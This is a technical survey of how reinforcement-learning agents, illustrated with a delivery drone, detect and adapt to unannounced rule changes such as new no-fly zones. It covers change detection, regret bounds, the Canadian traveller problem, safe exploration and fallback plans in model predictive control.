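Suppose a drone's attempt to move north has succeeded 90 times out of 100, and then fails three times in a row. The old forecaster gives those failures probabilities of 0.108, 0.117 and 0.125, which multiply to 0.0016. A new forecaster that started at the first failure gives them ½, ⅔ and ¾, which multiply to 0.25. If the old forecaster had a weight of 1 before the failures and the new one started with 0.01, their weights are now 0.0016 and 0.0025, so the algorithm restarts. After only two failures, the old forecaster would still have had the larger weight.

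The starting weight controls the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Alami and colleagues prove that a small enough weight keeps the chance of a false alarm during a stable period below any chosen δ, and that a large enough weight bounds the detection delay with probability at least 1 − δ. A weight of about one over the number of observations since the last restart meets both conditions. When false alarms are rare and the stable period is long, the delay grows as log(1/δ) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same form as for CUSUM.

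The algorithm runs its test on the sequence of states, so it detects changes in where actions lead. It can miss a new no-fly zone that appears only as a penalty, because the transitions stay the same. The divergence between old and new transitions is then zero, which makes the bound on the detection delay infinite. A designer could sort rewards into categories and run the same test on them, but the published guarantee covers only transitions.

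The guarantee on lost reward is also loose. Its main term is 34LO√(ATK log(T/δ)), for O states, A actions, K changes in T steps, and at most L steps on average to get from any state to any other. With 5 states, 2 actions, L = 5, 5 changes, 50,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.2 million, but the agent cannot lose more than 50,000 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The simulations are better evidence. Alami and colleagues generated random worlds whose transitions and rewards changed abruptly, and ran 100 versions of each size for 50,000 steps. Their agent earned nearly as much reward as one that was given the change times and restarted at each one. It also earned more than agents that used scheduled restarts or sliding windows, some of which were given the number or total size of the changes in advance.

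An agent with scheduled restarts discards its data at fixed times, whether or not anything has changed. One competing agent restarted at steps i³/K², where K is the number of changes and i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For five changes in 50,000 steps, this schedule gives 107 restarts, and the gap between them grows to more than 1,300 steps by the end. The agent relearns an unchanged world about a hundred times, and may still act on old data for a long time after a late change.

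A sliding window avoids sudden restarts by keeping only the most recent observations. If the mean reward falls from 1 to 0, the average over a window of 50 rewards takes 25 steps to reach 0.5. A window of 10 takes 5 steps, but its average has a standard error of 0.32, so noise alone will often look like a change. A variant gradually reduces the weight of older data and has the same trade-off between speed and noise.

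Some detectors with strong theoretical guarantees never detect a change in practice. MASTER, an algorithm published by Wei and Luo in 2021, runs copies of a learner over different time spans and restarts when rewards stray too far from what the copies predict. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that rewards cannot cross MASTER's alarm thresholds in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps. In the paper's test, MASTER chose among five options whose average payoffs changed, and it declared no changes in 4,000 runs of 100,000 steps each.

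In the same tests, a learner with a detector from the CUSUM family declared an average of 8.3 changes when there were 10 moderate ones. It declared only 1.2 when each change made the worst option the best by at most 0.05. These counts may include false alarms. Learners with such detectors lost less reward than MASTER in both cases. Missing a change matters less when the new best option is only slightly better than the others.

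An agent can also use the reward to decide whether a restart is worthwhile. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025), the agent compares three totals, each over the same number of episodes: what it earned while first learning, its best total since, and its current total. Suppose these are 40, 100 and 80. With n periods of that length left, carrying on should earn 80n and restarting should earn 40 + 100(n − 1), so restarting is worthwhile if more than three periods remain.

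Nonaka and colleagues paired this rule with a milder reset that keeps part of what the agent has learned. Compared with scheduled restarts, the combination cut dynamic regret (the reward lost compared with an agent that knew every change in advance) by 74% in randomly generated worlds and by 45% in a puzzle designed to be hard to explore. A method that resets only selected values, built on a different learning algorithm, cut regret by 91% in the puzzle. The team ran each trial only five times, and the milder reset requires knowing in advance a limit on the total amount of change. The explanation is still plausible, since the scheduled agent often restarted when its policy was working well.

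Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would miss a change that does not reduce the agent's reward. For example, if a no-fly zone disappears while the drone is taking a detour around it, the drone earns the same reward as before.

### Changes in places the agent does not visit

*Worksheet 9* (2019), from the university course CMPUT 397, reproduces two maze experiments from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. In the first, a barrier blocks the usual path after 1,000 steps, and the agent finds out when it runs into the barrier. In the second, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. The old path still works, so an agent that keeps to it receives no sign of the change. Sutton and Barto compare an ordinary agent with one that receives a bonus for exploring. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derive such bonuses from a statistical model of the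 agent's uncertainty and test them in mazes with moveable barriers.

An agent that learns efficiently in a fixed world is especially likely to miss a change that shows only in the reward. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) considers repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. In a fixed world, good policies lose reward only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, T, because they soon almost stop trying options that have looked poor. The paper proves that when payoffs can change, any such policy can lose at least on the order of T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T, because it hardly ever tries the option that has become the best.

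However, deliberate exploration did not always help in practice. In the five-option tests of 2024, learners that relied on their ordinary choices to reveal changes lost less reward than one that was forced to try every option regularly. With five options, an ordinary learner returns to each one now and then anyway, whereas a drone over a city has thousands of places it might never revisit.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) schedule exploration at fixed intervals. Each time, the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random and uses the results only to test for changes in rewards and transitions. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of √(SAH³NT), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in T episodes. DARLING matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, provided that changes are far enough apart and random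 actions reach every state often enough. They also report an error, which they believe cannot be fixed, in the proof of MASTER's guarantee.

Those conditions are demanding. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, the theorem has the agent act randomly in about one episode in 1,850 before the first restart. At any given step, at least one state occurs in no more than one random episode in 20, and the agent tries a particular action there one time in four. A single sample of that action therefore takes about 148,000 episodes on average, three times the length of the run. Gerogiannis and colleagues say that almost all of their experiments break the theorem's assumptions. DARLING nevertheless earned the most reward on all ten of their benchmarks with abrupt changes, which averaged up to 659 changes in 50,000 episodes, so its practical success does not depend on the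 conditions in the proof.

*Human Aware UAS Path Planning in Urban Environments using Nonstationary MDPs* (Allamaraju, Kingravi and colleagues, 2014) plans routes for a drone that should cross a city without flying over crowds, to protect people's privacy. The drone is not told where the crowds are or when they will move. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a random penalty of up to 1 when people are likely to see it. It uses these penalties to build a statistical map, a Gaussian process, which gives an expected penalty and a degree of uncertainty for every location.

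The uncertainty in such a map depends on where the drone has been, not on what it observed there. After a thorough survey, the uncertainty is low everywhere, and it stays low even when the crowds move. Allamaraju and colleagues therefore added a "fog of war" term, which raises the uncertainty as time passes. When the average uncertainty is too high, the drone stops following the best route to its destination and plans a path through the most uncertain areas.

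Their planner also stores maps of earlier crowd patterns. It sets aside observations that fit the current map badly, and once it has enough of them, it checks whether they match a stored map or need a new one. In 5,500 runs, 75 of them with a real quadrotor in an indoor model town, the crowds switched among four patterns. The planner with memory earned more reward than a single-map planner in three patterns and about the same in the first, where both had started.

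Both planners had the fog-of-war term, so the comparison measures the value of memory, not of revisiting. In the single-map planner, the term was too weak to undo its misplaced confidence in the first pattern. Allamaraju and colleagues recommend exploring as little as possible, because the drone is likely to fly over people while exploring. If the costs stood for a legal ban, each exploratory flight into a closed area would be a violation.

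### Learning a ban by breaking it

An agent that can learn of a new ban only through the penalty may have to break the ban to discover it. Suppose the drone would enter a certain cell at noon if there were no ban, and an unannounced ban on that cell begins at 11:59. By noon the drone has observed the same things it would have observed without the ban, so it still enters the cell. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the same point about agents that explore at random without prior knowledge, which must visit an undesirable state before they can label it undesirable.

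A larger penalty reduces the number of violations before the drone detects the change, but it cannot prevent the first. If the mean reward falls by one standard deviation, a drone that stays in the zone commits about 18 violations before its test raises an alarm. If it falls by five standard deviations, the divergence is 12.5 and the delay formula gives 0.7 steps, or one step in practice.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives the agent a clear yes-or-no damage signal and proves that the agent identifies every unsafe action in finite expected time. This limits the total damage while the rules stay fixed. When the rules change, the agent has to start again, and it may take actions that have become unsafe because it previously learned they were safe.

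Stopping after the first violation may also be too late, because the drone may already be in a dead end. The agent in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) therefore has to identify both unsafe states and states that look harmless but can lead to unsafe ones later.

To comply from the first step, the agent needs a source of information other than the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one where the agent must never touch water, even while learning. The environment gives the agent its distance to the nearest water at every step, so it can turn away in time. A drone could get equivalent information from a live map of closed airspace.

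Other methods give the agent this information before it starts. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers a constraint from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and a template for the rule. Its agent produced about as many safe trajectories as one given the constraint from the start, while an agent that pursued only reward earned the most reward and committed the most violations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes earlier work that gives the agent the exact constraint or a fully safe policy. But examples, constraints and safe policies collected before a change reflect the old rules, so a drone relying on them can still fly into a new no-fly zone.

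In the same paper, the agent can instead ask a mentor for help. This can work after an unannounced change if the mentor knows the current rules and the agent asks before it acts. An agent that is confident in its old map may not ask, so a designer might require approval for every action in places where rules are likely to change. In some similar tests of language-model agents, the agent learns of a rule only after it proposes an action that would break it, and can then choose a different action.

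## What can be proved about lost reward

An agent that is told every new rule immediately and in full has nothing to detect or relearn, but it can still lose reward because it may be in the wrong state when a rule changes. Dynamic regret measures this loss as how much less expected total reward the agent gets than one that knows all the changes in advance.

In the earlier corridor example, with 15 steps of charge and h = 0.2, a drone with foresight flies the short route if the corridor will stay open and the long route otherwise, and averages 7.95 steps. The replanning agent averages 20.51, so its dynamic regret is 12.56 steps. The change-modelling agent takes the long route and has a regret of 2.05 steps, the lowest possible there without foresight.

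Many older results use static regret instead, which compares the agent with the best single policy it could have followed throughout. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers both by comparing the agent with an arbitrary sequence of policies. If every policy in the sequence is the same, the result is static regret.

The competitive ratio is the agent's cost divided by the cost with foresight, in the worst case over everything that might happen. With plenty of charge, the replanning agent's worst case is a closure after step 3, when it flies 16 steps instead of 10, a ratio of 1.6. An agent that always takes the long route does worst when the corridor stays open, flying 10 steps instead of 6, a ratio of 1.67. With 15 steps of charge and a cost of 100 for a stranded delivery, the replanning agent's ratio rises to 10, while the long route's stays at 1.67. None of these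 ratios depends on the hazard rate h, which is useful when nobody knows h, but it also means that a closure expected once a century counts as much as one expected every week.

### A bound for announced changes

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the rules change L times, at moments that do not depend on what the agent does. Suppose also that the agent learns each new rule in full as it takes effect, and that under any of the rules it can get from any state to any other in at most D expected steps, where D is the diameter of the problem. If the agent switches at each change to the policy with the best long-run average reward under the new rules, its dynamic regret is at most 2(L + 1)D.

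The proof treats each of the L + 1 stretches between changes as an ordinary MDP with fixed rules. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two quantities it needs. One is ρ, the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain, which is the same from every starting state. The other is the bias h(s), which measures how much of a head start the agent has in state s. (This h is unrelated to the hazard rate.) The two satisfy

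ρ + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

The biases of two states can differ by at most D, because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one in D expected steps and misses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way.

In each state, the replanning agent takes the action that achieves the maximum. Its expected reward on that step is therefore ρ + h(s) minus the expected bias of the next state. When these rewards are added up over a segment of n steps, the bias terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

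expected reward = nρ + h(first state) − h(last state) ≥ nρ − D

The agent with foresight may take other actions, for instance to get into position for the next change. For those actions the equation becomes an inequality, so its expected reward in the segment is at most nρ + h(first state) − h(last state), with its own first and last states. That is no more than nρ + D. The two agents therefore differ by at most 2D in each segment, and by 2(L + 1)D over the whole run. (Both agents begin in the same state, so one D could be saved.)

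With D = 20 and a change every 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 40 per 1,000 steps, or 4% of the maximum reward. With a change every 100 steps, the bound rises to 40%, and with one every 40 steps it reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

The actual loss may be much smaller. For example, a drone might move along a line of 21 cells with a station at each end, 20 steps apart. It earns 1 for every step it spends at an open station. Only the west station is open for the first 1,000 steps, and only the east station for the next 1,000. A replanning drone that starts in the west stays there until the change, then flies for 20 steps without earning anything, and ends with 1,980. A drone that knows about the change in advance can leave 20 steps early, but it has to make the same flight and also ends with 1,980, so foresight gains nothing and the regret is zero.

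A forecast helps more when the agent has a choice to make before the change. Suppose both stations are open at first, the drone starts midway between them, and the west station closes after 1,000 steps. A replanning drone has no reason to prefer either station. If it picks the west one, it ends with a reward of 1,970, while a drone that foresees the closure goes east at the start and ends with 1,990. The difference of 20 equals D, so no bound much smaller than D per change can hold.

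Several of the assumptions can be relaxed at a known price. If the agent needs c steps to notice a change or work out a new plan, each change costs at most c more. If rewards span a range of width R instead of 1, the bound is R times as large. A designer who sets a heavy penalty for trespass therefore also weakens the guarantee on lost reward. The requirement that the agent learns the new rule in full is more important. Ortner and colleagues quote an earlier bound for an agent that has to learn transitions and rewards from experience and restarts on a schedule:

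regret ≤ 65 (L + 1)^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √(A log(T/δ))

Here T is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance that the bound fails. For the line of 21 cells with two actions, nine changes and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ steps. The bound for announced changes is 400, so it falls below T after 400 steps.

Lost reward can also be bounded using the total variation, the sum of the sizes of all changes in rewards and transitions, instead of the number of changes. This helps when many changes are small. A change in transitions can shift the best average reward by up to D times the size of the change, whereas a change in rewards can shift it by at most the size of the change. For example, a drone blown to the wrong place can spend many steps recovering, but a lower reward at one location reduces what it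 collects only when it visits that location.

Published bounds do not all use the same comparison. Alami and colleagues, for example, measure regret against the sum of the best average reward ρ at each step, instead of against an agent with full foresight. According to Ortner and colleagues, the choice of comparison changes the regret by at most order LD. That difference is negligible compared with their own bound, but it is as large as the bound for announced changes.

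### Where dead ends break the proof

The proof assumes that the agent can get from its current state to a better one. If any state is a dead end, D is infinite and the bound is useless. The drone stranded at the closed mouth of the corridor is in such a state.

Anything that runs on a battery can meet this requirement only if the model includes a way to recharge. Charge is part of the state and only falls during a flight, so without a charger a drone can never return to an earlier state. The bound may hold for a drone that makes thousands of deliveries and recharges between them, with D including the time to fly home and recharge. It does not apply to a single flight that ends on arrival.

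*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) gives an example in which expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. An agent must move at once to one of two states, and it can't leave the state it chooses. One of the states, selected at random, will later give a reward of 1 on every step, but the rewards start just beyond the k steps that the agent can foresee. Any agent therefore picks the wrong state half the time. Over 1,000 steps with k = 10, its expected regret is nearly 500.

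No planner could have done better in that example, since nothing distinguishes the two states in advance. In the corridor, the agent can take a safer route, the long one used by the reserve-keeping agent. But that route takes 4 extra steps per flight, which add up to 4,000 over 1,000 flights without a closure, so the reserve-keeping agent's regret grows with the number of flights even if the rules never change. Avoiding dead ends restores a small bound on regret only if the agent with foresight has to avoid them too.

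### Rewards that change on every step

If the rules change constantly, a bound that depends on the number of changes is useless. In research on "online" Markov decision processes, the reward function can change arbitrarily at every step, and the agent sees each one only after acting. An example would be a drone that receives a complete map of penalties at the end of every step.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent knows the transitions and that these stay fixed. Their algorithm keeps a set of weights in every state, one for each action. After each step, it uses the newly revealed rewards to work out the long-run value of every action under its current policy, and shifts weight towards the better ones. The algorithm competes with the best fixed policy, so the guarantee concerns static regret. After T steps, the average regret per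 step is at most

4τ² √(log A / T) + √(3τ log A / T) + 4τ / T

The mixing time τ measures how quickly the agent's starting position stops mattering. If two copies of the agent start in different places and follow the same policy, each step multiplies the gap between their probability distributions by at most e^(−1/τ). For τ = 10, the gap shrinks by at least about 10% per step.

The number of states does not appear in the bound, which is an advantage for large maps, but the convergence is slow. With τ = 10 and four actions, the guaranteed gap is 0.48 per step after a million steps and 0.05 after 100 million. The proof also requires the policy to change slowly, so that the agent's position keeps up with its current policy. A replanning agent instead switches its whole policy as soon as a rule changes.

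*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) describes an agent that plans less often, only at the start of each phase, with phases that gradually get longer. To plan, it averages all past rewards and finds the best policy for that average. It then adds small random amounts when it chooses actions. Over a million steps it would plan roughly 39,000 times, and its last phases would be about 34 steps long. Planning less often weakens the guarantee, with average regret falling roughly as T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/2). The paper also gives versions for an agent that sees only the rewards it receives, and for a comparison with policies that change infrequently.

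Both results require the rewards to be independent of the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues show why with an agent that repeatedly chooses left or right. An opponent watches each choice and puts a reward of 1 on the other side, so the agent never earns anything. On the same sequence of rewards, always going left or always going right would have earned rewards regularly. An aviation authority that closed airspace in response to the drone's flights could put the drone in a similar position.

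A more basic weakness is that static regret compares the agent with a fixed policy. At the two stations that opened in turn, the best fixed policy from the west earns about 1,000 out of 2,000, while the replanning drone earns 1,980. An algorithm that matched the fixed policy would have no static regret but would earn only about half of the available reward, so low static regret is weak evidence that an agent copes well with moving no-fly zones.

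Li and Li, in *Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes in Nonstationary Environments*, use dynamic regret. They again assume known, fixed transitions and rewards revealed after each step. Their algorithm plans for a weighted average of past rewards:

r̂ₜ = (1 − θ) rₜ₋₁ + θ r̂ₜ₋₁

When θ is close to 1, the agent has a long memory. When θ = 0, it plans as if the latest rewards will last forever, so it is a replanning agent whose information is one step old.

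They prove that its dynamic regret is at most a constant times the total variation of the rewards. The total variation is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any single reward at that step. If one station's reward drops from 1 to 0, that adds 1 to the total, while fifty changes of 0.01 at different steps add 0.5. The constant is smallest at θ = 0, where it equals 4κ + 2 with κ = 2n/(1 − q). The number of states is n, and q is the largest probability, over all policies and starting states, of not visiting a certain reference state in n steps. For ten states and q = 0.5, the constant is 162.

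No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Li and Li show that, for any permitted amount of variation, some sequence of rewards makes an agent without foresight lose an amount proportional to that variation. If the rewards change completely on every step, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, whatever the agent does.

In the simulations, memory helped or hurt depending on how the rewards changed. The tests used random problems with ten states and three actions, and regret was averaged over 20 runs. When the rewards were redrawn every ten steps, or drifted a little on each step, the best θ was close to 0. A larger θ did better when each step's rewards were picked at random, with equal chances, from two fixed functions. The latest rewards then don't help predict the next ones, so the average is the better forecast. Replanning on the current rules loses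 its advantage in such cases because it relies on rules lasting, as they usually do.

These theorems assume more about movement than the bound for announced changes, which requires only that the agent could reach any state if it tried. All of them require every fixed policy to settle into one long-run pattern, regardless of where the agent starts. A drone that can hover indefinitely breaks this condition, because the policy "stay where you are" leaves it wherever it began. Li and Li also require a state that the agent keeps revisiting under every policy, such as a depot it cannot avoid. They did not require their simulated problems to meet their assumptions, and the algorithm still did well.

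The other large assumption is that transitions are fixed. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004), an earlier version of their work, shows that the problem becomes computationally hard when transitions change as well as rewards. A no-fly zone written as a penalty changes only the rewards, so it stays within the easier problem.

### What look-ahead adds

With advance notice, an agent can foresee changes exactly, but only a short time ahead. If the authority in the corridor example announces each closure one step before it takes effect, a drone with 15 steps of charge hears of a closure at step 3 while it is only two steps out, and it can return and deliver in 14 steps. At h = 0.2, this notice reduces the drone's expected total from 20.51 steps to 8.78. Knowing the exact hazard rate without notice reduces it only to 10. Notice helps more here because it removes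 the dead end.

Zhang and colleagues analyse look-ahead in general. Their agent knows the rewards and transitions for the next k steps. At each step it works backwards from the end of that window to find the best plan, takes the first action, and repeats the calculation with the window moved forward by one. It gives no value to anything beyond the window. They prove that

dynamic regret ≤ T D γ^⌊k/J⌋

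where ⌊k/J⌋ is k/J rounded down, and γ is below 1. (Their D is the expected time needed to reach the best state when that state may itself move over time.) The rules may change on every step, and the total amount of change does not matter.

The numbers J and γ come from a mixing condition. It requires that, for any two starting states and any two policies, the probability distributions over the agent's state after J steps have a positive overlap. The overlap is the sum of the smaller probabilities at each state. If one distribution gives two states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The number γ is 1 minus the smallest overlap across all cases. Not knowing what lies beyond the window matters only if the agent's present action affects where it will be by then. That influence is multiplied by at most γ every J steps, so the regret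 falls exponentially as k grows.

The look-ahead window may need to be long. With D = 20, J = 20 and γ = 0.5, a look-ahead of 100 steps limits the loss to 0.63 per step, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. At 200 steps the limit is 0.02. If the world changes only every 1,000 steps, the announced-change bound limits the loss to 0.04 with no look-ahead, and the look-ahead bound is not tighter until the look-ahead length k reaches 180. Look-ahead has the stronger guarantee when changes are frequent. The true loss can be zero well before the bound is close to zero, because the agent chooses correctly whenever the best action is better than the alternatives by more than the remaining error.

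Wind that scatters a drone might create the required overlap, but precise control and hovering prevent it. Two drones that hover in different places never overlap, however long they wait. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) bounds the dynamic regret of a robot that can update only a limited number of times. It uses a weaker condition, which requires overlap only between the robot's policy and the best one. Two drones heading for the same station could satisfy this, even if both could have hovered elsewhere.

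A forecast can get worse with distance and still be useful, because in the general version of the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, errors about distant steps count exponentially less than errors about near ones. They tested this on a simulated queue with three servers of very different speeds and a fluctuating number of incoming jobs. When the variance of the forecast error grew to 40 times its initial value over a ten-step window, average regret only about doubled. With accurate forecasts of at least eight steps, their planner did better than two standard scheduling rules. Neither rule replans from a model of present conditions, so the experiment does not show how much a replanning agent would have gained.

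### Roads found blocked on the way

The Canadian traveller problem is a version of replanning with late information. A traveller starts with a complete map that gives the length of every road, but discovers that a road is blocked only on reaching it. *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (Bar-Noy and Schieber, 1991) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that finding a strategy with a given competitive ratio is computationally hard when the number of possible blockages is not fixed.

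*The canadian traveller problem and its competitive analysis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2008) studies a greedy strategy, which is the replanning agent in another setting. The traveller assumes that every road not known to be blocked is open, follows the shortest route, and finds a new shortest route from the current position after each blockage. If at most k roads are blocked, the journey can be up to 2^(k+1) − 1 times as long as the shortest open route.

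To see why it cannot be longer, let the best open route have length d. The first planned route is no longer than d, because the traveller's map includes every open road. At the first blockage, the traveller has covered at most d and could go back to the start and take the best open route, so the new plan is no longer than 2d. At the next blockage, the traveller has covered at most 3d, so by the same argument the new plan is no longer than 4d. Each blockage can double the limit on the next stretch, so the total distance after k blockages is at most d + 2d + 4d + … + 2ᵏd = (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)d.

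A map with two blockages comes close to this limit:

| Road | Length in km | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to clinic | 100 | Open |
| Depot to A | 98 | Open |
| A to clinic | 1 | Blocked |
| A to B | 196 | Open |
| B to clinic | 1 | Blocked |

The greedy traveller sets out through A, because that route is 99 km and the direct road is 100 km. At A, the last kilometre is blocked. Going on through B is 197 km, and going back to the depot and taking the direct road is 198 km, so the traveller goes on to B. The last kilometre is blocked there too, and the only way left is back through A to the depot and then along the direct road, which is 394 km. The journey totals 98 + 196 + 394 = 688 km, or 6.88 times the length of the direct road. As the differences between the route lengths shrink, the ratio approaches 7.

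Another strategy returns to the start after every blockage and takes the shortest remaining route from there. On this map it travels 296 km: 98 km out, 98 km back and 100 km on the direct road. It wastes at most 2d on each blockage, so its ratio is at most 2k + 1. *Canadians Should Travel Randomly* credits this "reposition" strategy to Westphal, who also proved that no deterministic strategy has a better ratio. To see why, suppose k + 1 separate roads of equal length lead from the depot to the clinic, and the first k that the traveller tries are blocked at the far end. The traveller makes k return trips and one final trip, whatever order they try the roads in.

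With one blockage, both ratios are 3. With two they are 7 and 5, and with ten they are 2,047 and 21. Choosing roads at random can lower the expected ratio further if the blockages are fixed beforehand. On the map of separate roads, if only one road is open, a traveller who tries them in random order meets k/2 blockages on average, so the expected ratio is k + 1. *A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for the Canadian Traveller Problem* (Westover, Sheffield and Chang, 2022) summarizes a strategy that is optimal for maps whose routes meet only at the start and the destination.

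Repositioning has a better worst case, but greedy replanning can be better on ordinary maps. In a city grid, suppose the destination is 20 blocks straight ahead and the street is blocked after 15. The greedy traveller goes round the obstruction and arrives after 22 blocks, which is also the length of the best open route. The repositioning traveller walks 15 blocks to the obstruction, 15 back to the start and then 22 along the open route, for a total of 52. Greedy replanning is risky where a short detour leads to another dead end far from the start, and a designer can check a map for such places before choosing a strategy.

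The traveller's blockages exist from the start, whereas airspace can close during the flight, but the same bad case can still occur. If both one-kilometre roads close just as the traveller reaches them, an immediate announcement comes too late to help, and the greedy journey is still 688 km. Closures during the journey can also be worse than anything in the original problem, because both ratios depend on the traveller being able to go back along roads already used. If the road behind can close too, the traveller may have no way out, and no limit on the number of blockages, however low, guarantees a finite ratio.

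## What can be proved about staying within the rules

A bound on lost reward does not limit violations, because when the penalty is small, an agent can gain more by trespassing than it loses. Compliance needs its own proof, and in the hardest case no proof exists. If a no-fly zone can open around a drone and take effect immediately, the drone is in violation before it can act, whatever algorithm it uses. An agent can guarantee compliance only by never entering a place where a zone might open, which for a delivery drone may mean never taking off.

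### How much notice a guarantee needs

An authority can make compliance possible by giving notice, or by granting a grace period in which aircraft already inside may finish leaving. For a single closure, a drone can comply if it can receive the message, work out a new plan and leave within the notice and grace period combined. At 15 metres per second, a drone at the centre of a zone with a radius of 2 km needs 133 seconds to fly out, or 143 if planning takes ten. If the rule applies only to aircraft in the air, the drone could also land, provided there is somewhere suitable below. Descending from 100 metres at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds.

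A drone that leaves one zone before it closes can still break the rules if another closure is announced on the way. Suppose a drone flies along a line of cells numbered 0 to 10, one cell per step, with a landing pad at each end that no closure affects. The authority gives two steps' notice of each closure. When the drone is in cell 5, the authority announces that cells 3 to 6 will close, so the drone heads east and reaches cell 7 just in time. But one step after the first announcement, while the drone is still in cell 6, the authority announces that cells 7 to 9 will close as well. When that closure takes effect, the drone is in cell 8. It could not have avoided both closures, because any other move would have left it inside the first zone.

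With five steps' notice, the drone can always comply. The nearest pad is never more than five steps away, so a drone that turns for it at the first announcement arrives by the time the closure takes effect. Any closure announced later takes effect later still, when the drone is already on the pad. The general condition is that from every state it enters, the agent can reach a permanent refuge within the notice period, by a route that all the rules announced so far allow. The agent need not turn back at every announcement, and may carry on as long as its next state also has such a route. (The battery check in the corridor example has the same form, with charge in place of notice.)

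### A fallback at the end of every plan

The standard safety proof comes from model predictive control (MPC), which is the replanning loop with a fixed number of look-ahead steps. Each plan can be safe for those steps and still lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.

A controller that avoids this danger has a property called recursive feasibility. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) defines this to mean that if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, assuming no disturbances or modelling errors.

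To get this property, the planner accepts only plans that end in a state where the agent can safely stay. Suppose a drone has a plan of five actions, u₀ to u₄, which takes it through states x₁ to x₅, and x₅ is on a landing pad. The drone carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁. If the planner then runs out of time without finding a new plan, the drone can use the rest of the old one, u₁ to u₄, as its fallback plan. These actions lead through states the planner has already checked, and the drone can add "stay on the pad" as a fifth action. So it has a permitted five-step plan from x₁, and by the same argument from x₂, and so on. The planner can switch to a better plan whenever it finds one, as long as that plan also ends in a state where the drone can safely stay.

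The final states must form a control-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the agent in it. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* describes such sets as extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to compute when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. A drone parked on a pad is an easy case. Hovering does not qualify because the battery runs down. Similarly, aircraft crews have run low on fuel while waiting outside closed airspace.

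Landing can also be unsafe if nobody has checked the landing site. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that loses its camera-based obstacle detector and drops into trees or onto a road. At every step, the paper's controller computes one plan to pursue the task and another to reach a "safe recovery set" within a fixed number of steps without using the detector. A recovery policy must be able to keep the drone in that set under any disturbance within known limits. For a quadrotor, the set could be all states with zero altitude and speed at suitable sites.

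The fallback works because it does not rely on the component that may fail. A fallback for rule changes should likewise end in a state that stays permitted whatever the next rule is.

### When a new rule crosses the fallback

The proof reuses states that the planner checked under the old rules. If a new zone covers x₃, the old fallback is no longer permitted, and the proof no longer shows that the drone has a plan. Several papers assume this never happens.

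In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), the set of permitted states for any future moment can only grow as that moment approaches. Similarly, in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019), a controller learns unknown parameters of its own system and the range of possible values can only shrink, so in both cases new information can only make planning easier.

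Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, need this only along the old plan. They write a constraint as g(x, u) ≤ 0 for state x and action u. At every remaining state and action in the old plan, they require

g(x, u) after the update ≤ g(x, u) before the update

A new zone could then open anywhere except across the route the agent is already following. They also assume a safe set in which all constraints always hold, including those not yet known, and note that engineers often make this assumption for systems at rest.

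Moving obstacles can satisfy such a condition because they have a top speed. Suppose a planner treats every place a car could reach in three seconds as blocked at the three-second mark. One second later, it measures the car's position again. Everywhere the car can reach in the remaining two seconds was already inside the blocked region, so the update can only free up space. This argument doesn't cover no-fly zones, because an official can declare one anywhere.

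Advance notice of rule changes can replace a limit on how fast the rules change. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes that the controller knows the constraints for the next N steps, so previously unknown constraints can affect only the end of the plan. The last N − 1 actions of the previous plan therefore remain valid, and a baseline safe controller adds one more action at the end.

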